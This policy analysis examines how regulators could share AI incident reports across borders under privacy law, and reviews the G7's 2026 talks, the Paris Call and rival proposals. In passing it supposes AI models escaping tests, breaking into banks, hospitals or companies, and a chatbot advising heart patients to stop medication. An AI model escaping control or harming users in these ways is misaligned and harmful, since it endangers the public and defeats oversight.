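The French arrangement is the better model for an AI agreement because of how it handles complaints. In July 2020, after the 2019 arrangement but before the French one, the EU's highest court issued its second ruling against the EU–US deals. That December the EDPB, citing the ruling, wrote that if an arrangement relies on mediation or arbitration to protect people's rights, the outcome must be binding. An AI regulator that copied the 2019 text would probably have to strengthen it.

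Neither arrangement settled whether a European investment firm could send its clients' data straight to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC feared that the GDPR would prevent it from obtaining records, so it stopped approving applications from British and EU investment advisers to register in the United States. According to Sidley's *SEC Lifts Moratorium on Registration of UK-Based Managers* (2020), it began considering British firms' applications again in October 2020, after the UK's privacy regulator helped persuade it that the GDPR's exceptions were broad enough.

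The SEC did not resume processing registration applications from Swiss investment advisers until June 2025. FINMA's *Applications from Swiss asset managers being processed again in the USA* (2025) attributes the change to talks between the SEC and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. They agreed on how Swiss firms could send records directly to the SEC and how the SEC could examine the firms in Switzerland. Applications from much of the EU were still on hold that month, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Lifts Moratorium on Registering Swiss Investment Advisers* (2025).

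The same problem could arise with New York's rule that a developer must send the state copies of its incident reports. If a country outside the EU adopted that rule, a developer based in Paris would need its own legal grounds for sending users' data to that country's regulator. Leaving personal data out of the first report would avoid this problem.

### Two deaths and forty conversations

Suppose that in 2028 a developer updates a chatbot that people use for health questions. Over the next month it tells some users with heart disease to stop taking their medicine. Two of them die, one in Portugal and one in Ohio. The developer gives the AI Office 20 conversations in which European users received this advice, and a new federal regulator in Washington 20 conversations in which American users did. The two regulators have an arrangement for sharing trade secrets but not personal data.

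| When the AI Office could send it | Material | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The model version and date of the update; the number of deaths and suspected cases; the type of advice; any temporary fix; an invented question that makes the model repeat the mistake | Nobody can identify a user from it |
| After pseudonymisation | For each conversation, a code number, the user's age group, the number of messages before the bad advice, the settings in use, and the model's answer with personal details removed | Washington has no reasonable means of identifying the users; otherwise the AI Office needs an arrangement or an exception |
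| Only under an arrangement | Full conversations, medical records, account details, and the names of relatives and doctors | Extra safeguards for health data, an independent complaints procedure and limits on passing the data on |

The first category is enough for Washington to reproduce the fault and warn the public, and it contains nothing that any user wrote.

Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes, while the sender keeps the key. It works badly for long conversations, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses, and these details can identify them even without their names. The death in Portugal may have been in the newspapers. An official in Washington who read that a bus driver in Porto had stopped taking heart medicine could match the conversation to the news story, so the AI Office would have to remove the driver's job, his town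 and the exact dates.

The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, although member states may have their own rules. The AI Office still could not simply send the Portuguese man's conversations, because they might describe his wife's depression or name his cardiologist.

The law on coded data is also changing. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court wrote that an IP address can be personal data for a recipient who has reasonably likely means of identifying the user, according to Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026). The court has yet to rule. In October, EU governments agreed to seek a new GDPR provision on when people remain identifiable after codes replace their names, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). They still have to negotiate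 it with the European Parliament.

The two regulators could learn a good deal without exchanging any conversations if they agreed on a list of questions and each answered them from the half of the conversations it holds. Suppose the AI Office finds that 15 of its 20 users had switched on a feature that lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations, and the US regulator finds that 16 of its 20 had. Together that is 31 of 40, while the developer reports that only a tenth of the people who ask the chatbot health questions use the feature. The regulators would then have good reason to have the feature switched off while the developer investigates.

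The United States could also send its half of the 40 conversations to the EU's AI Office, if American secrecy law allowed, because the GDPR does not restrict sending personal data into the EU. The AI Office could then compare all 40 and send back its conclusions without names.

Counts would not show whether the developer had left out embarrassing conversations, or whether the model had used the same persuasive phrases on both victims. If the regulators wanted to know, investigators on one side would have to read the originals. The AI Office could try the public-interest exception if Washington needed only one European conversation to stop further deaths, but an arrangement would be much safer if Washington needed all 20, and then more as new cases appeared.

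### How much of an obstacle is privacy law?

The main argument for treating privacy law as a serious barrier is that it can cause long delays. The PCAOB had no agreement with France from 2019 to 2021, Belgium needed two years of negotiations, and some European investment firms waited about seven years to register with the SEC. Delays this long would matter for AI because a chatbot can harm many people in a month. Officials who fear breaking the law may also refuse to send information they could lawfully share, such as the kind in the first row of the table.

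The opposing view is that regulators have already solved the problem and only need to do the paperwork. The EDPB reviewed the securities arrangement in under six weeks. It also suggested that other European audit regulators could use the French text as a model, and Belgium soon had a similar agreement. Nor was the text of the law always the obstacle. The UK's data protection law was still materially the same as the EU's in January 2021, according to Akin Gump's *U.K. Privacy Regulator Clarifies How U.K. Firms May Respond* (2021), yet the SEC accepted British applications while it held up those from the EU. The Swiss privacy authority cleared transfers in May 2021, but the deadlock lasted four more years, according to Mondaq's *SEC Resumes Processing Applications for Swiss Investment Advisers*. Privacy law does not explain the whole delay, because the SEC and FINMA also had to agree on inspections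 in Switzerland.

The second view is more convincing for most AI reports, because employees' names resemble the data in an audit file and regulators can remove personal data from many other documents without losing much. It is less convincing for conversations about health. The French audit regulator could promise to send no sensitive data because the PCAOB did not need any, but AI regulators could not compare these conversations in full if they made the same promise.

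The EDPB allows agreements that cover sensitive data, with additional safeguards, which might include special training for the few officials who can read the files, tighter security and stricter limits on use. The American side would also need the equivalent of the PCAOB's hearing officer and reviewer. No statute gives CAISI a complaints body, so Congress would do best to include one in any law that sets up a federal AI regulator.

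Allies could begin with an arrangement, based on the French text, that covers employees' names and coded case records. They could add full conversations once the receiving regulator had the staff and complaints procedure to protect them. The EDPB advises regulators to consult the data protection authorities early. AI regulators should do so before the first deaths, because negotiations could take two years and victims' relatives are unlikely to accept that as a reason for not comparing the files.

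## The G7's attempt at a joint group in 2026

In 2026 France, which held the G7 presidency, asked the other members to support a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information on risks and incidents. The United States refused to join a statement with the other six, and the talks had apparently not resumed by 5 December. France, Canada, Britain and others have meanwhile started or proposed alternatives, but none of these alternatives yet requires developers to report incidents.

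### A cautious declaration, then an American order

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and issued a declaration that day (G7, 2026). In it, they recognised that AI models may have design flaws, and that malicious actors might misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised to start discussions, involving the OECD and members of the testing institutes' network, on making risk assessments easier to compare, but they did not promise to share information on incidents.

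The ministers described their approach to these risks as favourable to innovation. Their main dispute with the United States was over AI's impact on energy, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). The G7 had been more willing to discuss AI's dangers a few years earlier. Lawfare contrasts the group's 2023 code of conduct, which covered tests for biological threats, with a 2025 statement that dealt almost entirely with AI's benefits.

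On 12 June, three days before the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Mythos finds flaws in software, which helps defenders but could also help attackers. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality to comply, so it shut down both models for all customers, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The company said the security concern did not justify the order.

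President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Some European executives were more sympathetic to Washington. Uljan Sharka, who leads the Italian developer Domyn, said he did not blame Trump, because Anthropic had advertised how good its models were at finding vulnerabilities, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

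### The "trusted partners" scheme

At Évian the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks.

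The G7 appears never to have set up the scheme. The statement from its digital ministers' October meeting listed the group's existing channels for this kind of work, which did not include a trusted-partner scheme. Macron's forecast did not depend on the scheme, because Washington could widen access by lifting or narrowing its order.

The scheme would have dealt with access, not oversight. A French ministry admitted as a partner could have used Mythos to look for security flaws in its software, but Anthropic would not have had to tell it about an escaped agent or a theft of weights. The scheme might still have helped with oversight later. To choose partners, American officials would have had to judge which governments could keep a dangerous model secure, and they would have to make much the same judgement before sending those governments confidential reports.

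### France's proposal and the statement of 20 October

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win commitments to a high-level group. The group would have tested advanced models and shared information about their risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

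All seven members, the EU and the OECD attended the second meeting, held online on 20 October. The fullest account of the resulting statement comes from 春夏冬, who used the Japanese government's translation. The participants discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release. The statement called for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. It favoured using existing work, such as that of the testing institutes' network, the international standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, with developers taking part voluntarily.

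The high-level group appeared in the statement only as one option for strengthening coordination. Its job would have been to connect parts of the G7 that already deal with AI security, especially when a serious problem developed quickly. A footnote listed four of them:

- the digital and technology working group
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies
- the cyber expert group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities
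- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7

Connecting these groups would be useful in an emergency. If an AI agent broke into several banks, officials in each of the four groups might know part of what had happened. But a liaison group would have a much narrower role than the body Le Hénanff described, which would test models. Without its own evaluators or a right to information from developers, the group could only pass on what its members already knew.

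France issued the October text as a chair's statement, which is the presiding country's account of the discussion. It therefore did not commit the United States, Japan or the United Kingdom to anything. A joint declaration, like the one in May, needs every member's approval.

### Two accounts of the American refusal

Le Hénanff told the French Senate on 4 November that the United States was not ready to issue a joint statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026). She regretted this and said that France would continue with its European partners, drawing on INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating AI, and the public research institute Inria.

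A White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, objected that France had suggested a body without clearly defined responsibilities, which would create needless bureaucracy. The official also pointed to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

Both accounts could be true. Le Hénanff's is mainly about timing and the official's about design. France could offer the same text again in a few months if the Americans wanted to finish their own assessment, but it would have to write a more precise one if they disliked the design.

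The complaint about vagueness has some basis, since a body that tests models is very different from one that connects committees. But governments often agree to create a group before they settle its duties, and neither account mentions an American counterproposal. If France had offered something narrower, such as one emergency contact in each country and a common form for reporting incidents, the response would have shown whether vagueness was the real objection.

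Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December. France hosted a G7 meeting on AI on 4 December, but it was about competition in the resources that AI companies need, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). France has little time left, because the United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda.

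### The Paris Call

Five days after the Senate hearing, Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, researchers and company executives. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were:

- six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
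- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society and research organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Foreign officials could then compare two developers' tests more easily than they can using the free text of most Hiroshima reports, at least for results that neither developer considered sensitive.

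ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notifications about incidents, including those involving cybersecurity and loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

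*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA criticised the Call as weak. The Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google and Meta did not sign it. Signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise mostly restates existing law in France, Finland and the Netherlands, which apply the EU's AI Act. It will add little in Canada, which has no reporting duty for developers, until the government adopts a standard.

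The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, but their governments were not among the first to sign. The published list of participants included no official EU representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The omission is strange for a plan to share incident warnings, since the EU's AI Office already receives such reports by law.

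### Other proposals

Canada wants a new international AI safety organisation, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed one with his foreign counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The government now calls it a "global technology stability board". It would resemble the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said on 3 December that the need for the board was more urgent. He was speaking days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He would not say whether the board was certain to be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

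On 15 October the G7's finance ministers agreed to something smaller: tabletop exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an imaginary AI-driven cyberattack. They will use the results to revise their emergency manuals and may invite private banks, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

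Company leaders had made their own proposals at Évian. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the government leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". He wanted an "international forum" that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. In his reported remarks, he did not ask for the United States to lead it.

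Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants to use that position to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in December. He has also asked the UK's testing institute to work with industry on new international standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has welcomed the initiative, according to elbalad.news' *كندا*.

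| Proposal | Members | Powers | Information shared | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French high-level group | G7 | Test models, or only connect existing G7 groups | Risks and incidents | None announced |
| Paris Call | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 other organisations at first; open to more | Common evaluation framework; no joint body yet | Non-sensitive test results; warnings of serious incidents | No deadlines or penalties |
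| Canadian board | Undecided | Probably monitoring and recommendations | Undecided | None announced |
| G7 finance exercises | Finance ministries and central banks, perhaps with banks | Rehearse responses and revise manuals | Lessons from simulated attacks | None |
| UN framework | Open to all countries | To be negotiated | Undecided | Independent oversight, with no details yet |
| Amodei and Hassabis's alliance | The United States and its allies | Set rules for AI | Undecided | None agreed |
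| Altman's forum | Undecided | Set testing standards and analyse risks | Analysis of capabilities and risks | None announced |
| British coalition | Willing governments | To be announced | To be announced | To be announced |

The finance exercises are the most likely to produce results soon, because they have a narrow task and existing staff. They could also expose practical problems that declarations can hide, such as officials not knowing whom to call at an AI company or receiving a warning too late. Those officials would then have a specific reason to ask for better reports.

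The Paris Call is closest in content to what France wanted from the G7, and it has the advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest frontier developers, signed it. The companies' own plans for an international body deserve some caution, because a developer that helps write the testing standard may favour the tests it already runs. However, it also knows better than most governments which tests work.

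### Why the G7 did not agree

The members wanted different things from cooperation. Le Hénanff wanted shared tests and incident reports. At Évian, Macron's most immediate aim was access to American models, and he also had a French industry to promote. The American administration wanted to speed up innovation and had used a G20 meeting in early September to contrast its approach with Europe's, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Some participants at Évian saw AI as a commercial and strategic contest with China. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO that the G7 countries and their allies needed to win the AI race (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026).

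These differences explain why Washington might see a joint safety group as a route to European-style regulation, but they do not explain everything. The American administration approved the May declaration, which acknowledged several of the same risks, and the G7 finance ministers agreed on their AI exercises only five days before the October meeting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also told Axios that the two sides often end up dealing with the same safety concerns. The United States apparently accepts joint work on AI when the task is limited and clearly benefits its own institutions.

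The lack of a federal reporting regime better explains the timing. Trump had signed the White House Accord with the developers only three weeks before the October meeting, and its minimum standards were not due until January 2027. The administration had not yet decided what to ask of its own companies, so it had good reason not to promise other countries access to the information those companies would provide. This fits Le Hénanff's report that the Americans wanted to finish their own assessment first.

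However, a country does not need a reporting law to join a group. Britain, Canada and Japan have no law that makes frontier developers report incidents, yet Le Hénanff's account implies that all three would have joined the statement. CAISI, the American testing institute, already had evaluation results it could have discussed. If the United States still refuses after its standards are ready, the missing regime was probably more of an excuse than the real reason for refusing.

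Distrust after the June order is the weakest of the three explanations, because the governments with the most reason for distrust wanted the group, and the government that refused was the United States, which had issued the order. The order did damage confidence in Europe, where it deepened worries about depending on American technology. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, observes that AI companies were asking for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

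The order may have had an indirect effect, because it showed that the administration treated the strongest models as a national security matter. Officials who think that way will hesitate to describe a model's dangerous abilities to six other governments. This is a guess, since the White House official did not give it as a reason.

General hostility between the allies is not a convincing cause either. On 10 November the United States joined the other G7 countries in a long foreign ministers' declaration on Ukraine, Iran and other matters (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*, 2026).

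### Could the other six go ahead?

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK could start a group of their own, but they may agree less than Le Hénanff's account suggests. Of the six, only France and Canada were among the first to sign the Paris Call. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

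The six would have some real sources of information. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from American developers and share them under a confidentiality arrangement, and Britain has an experienced testing institute. Canada and Britain renewed their own partnership on AI security on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

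They would know least about unreleased models on American servers, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 began. If such a model escaped from a test in California and broke into a company in Toronto, Canada could not demand a report. California and the AI Office might not be entitled to one either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The simplest remedy is to ask developers to send a first notice of any serious incident to every government at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised through the Paris Call to improve warnings of such incidents, and the six governments could give them a common form and a list of emergency contacts. Google, Meta and xAI would need separate agreements. A company could still withhold an embarrassing report, so governments with enough purchasing power should make the notices a condition of public contracts.

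Washington could obstruct even this. It might classify the details of an incident or forbid a developer from discussing a model's abilities with foreign officials. The six would find it hard to retaliate, because their companies and public services rely on American models. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) compared suddenly losing those models to suddenly losing critical minerals from China. Macron counters that the dependence is mutual, since foreign customers will not buy a product that Washington may switch off. That gives American companies a reason to lobby for cooperation, but lobbying works too slowly to get a warning to Toronto on the day of an attack.

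A group of six is therefore worth starting for the forms, contacts and joint exercises, all of which the United States could use if it joined later. The six should not design it as a rival to American policy. A short written list of duties would also address the White House's complaint that the French proposal was vague.

### Does China's absence matter?

China's absence is probably an advantage for confidential reporting. The G7 governments worry about Chinese theft of model weights and Chinese competition, and Macron said at Évian that democracies wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes. American developers would share much less with a group that included Beijing, and the United States would be even less likely to join it.

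Warnings are different, because an escaped agent can reach a server in any country. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model and it entered a hospital's computers in Osaka, the G7 would have no report from the company that knew most about it. Testing institutes can help a little by examining Chinese models once they are available, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but they cannot see what happens in a Chinese laboratory before then. The G7 would also need Chinese help if copies of an American model were running on servers in Shenzhen, because only Chinese authorities or companies could shut those servers down.

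A warning could give the date, the type of attack, the signs of intrusion to search for and a telephone number without including anything that Beijing could use to build a better model. Countries that are not allies already report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Allied governments could keep their detailed files among themselves and offer to exchange these short notices with China, perhaps through the G20 or the framework that Guterres wants. China might not reciprocate, and a false or incomplete notice would be hard to check. Even so, sending a warning carries little risk compared with leaving the copies running.
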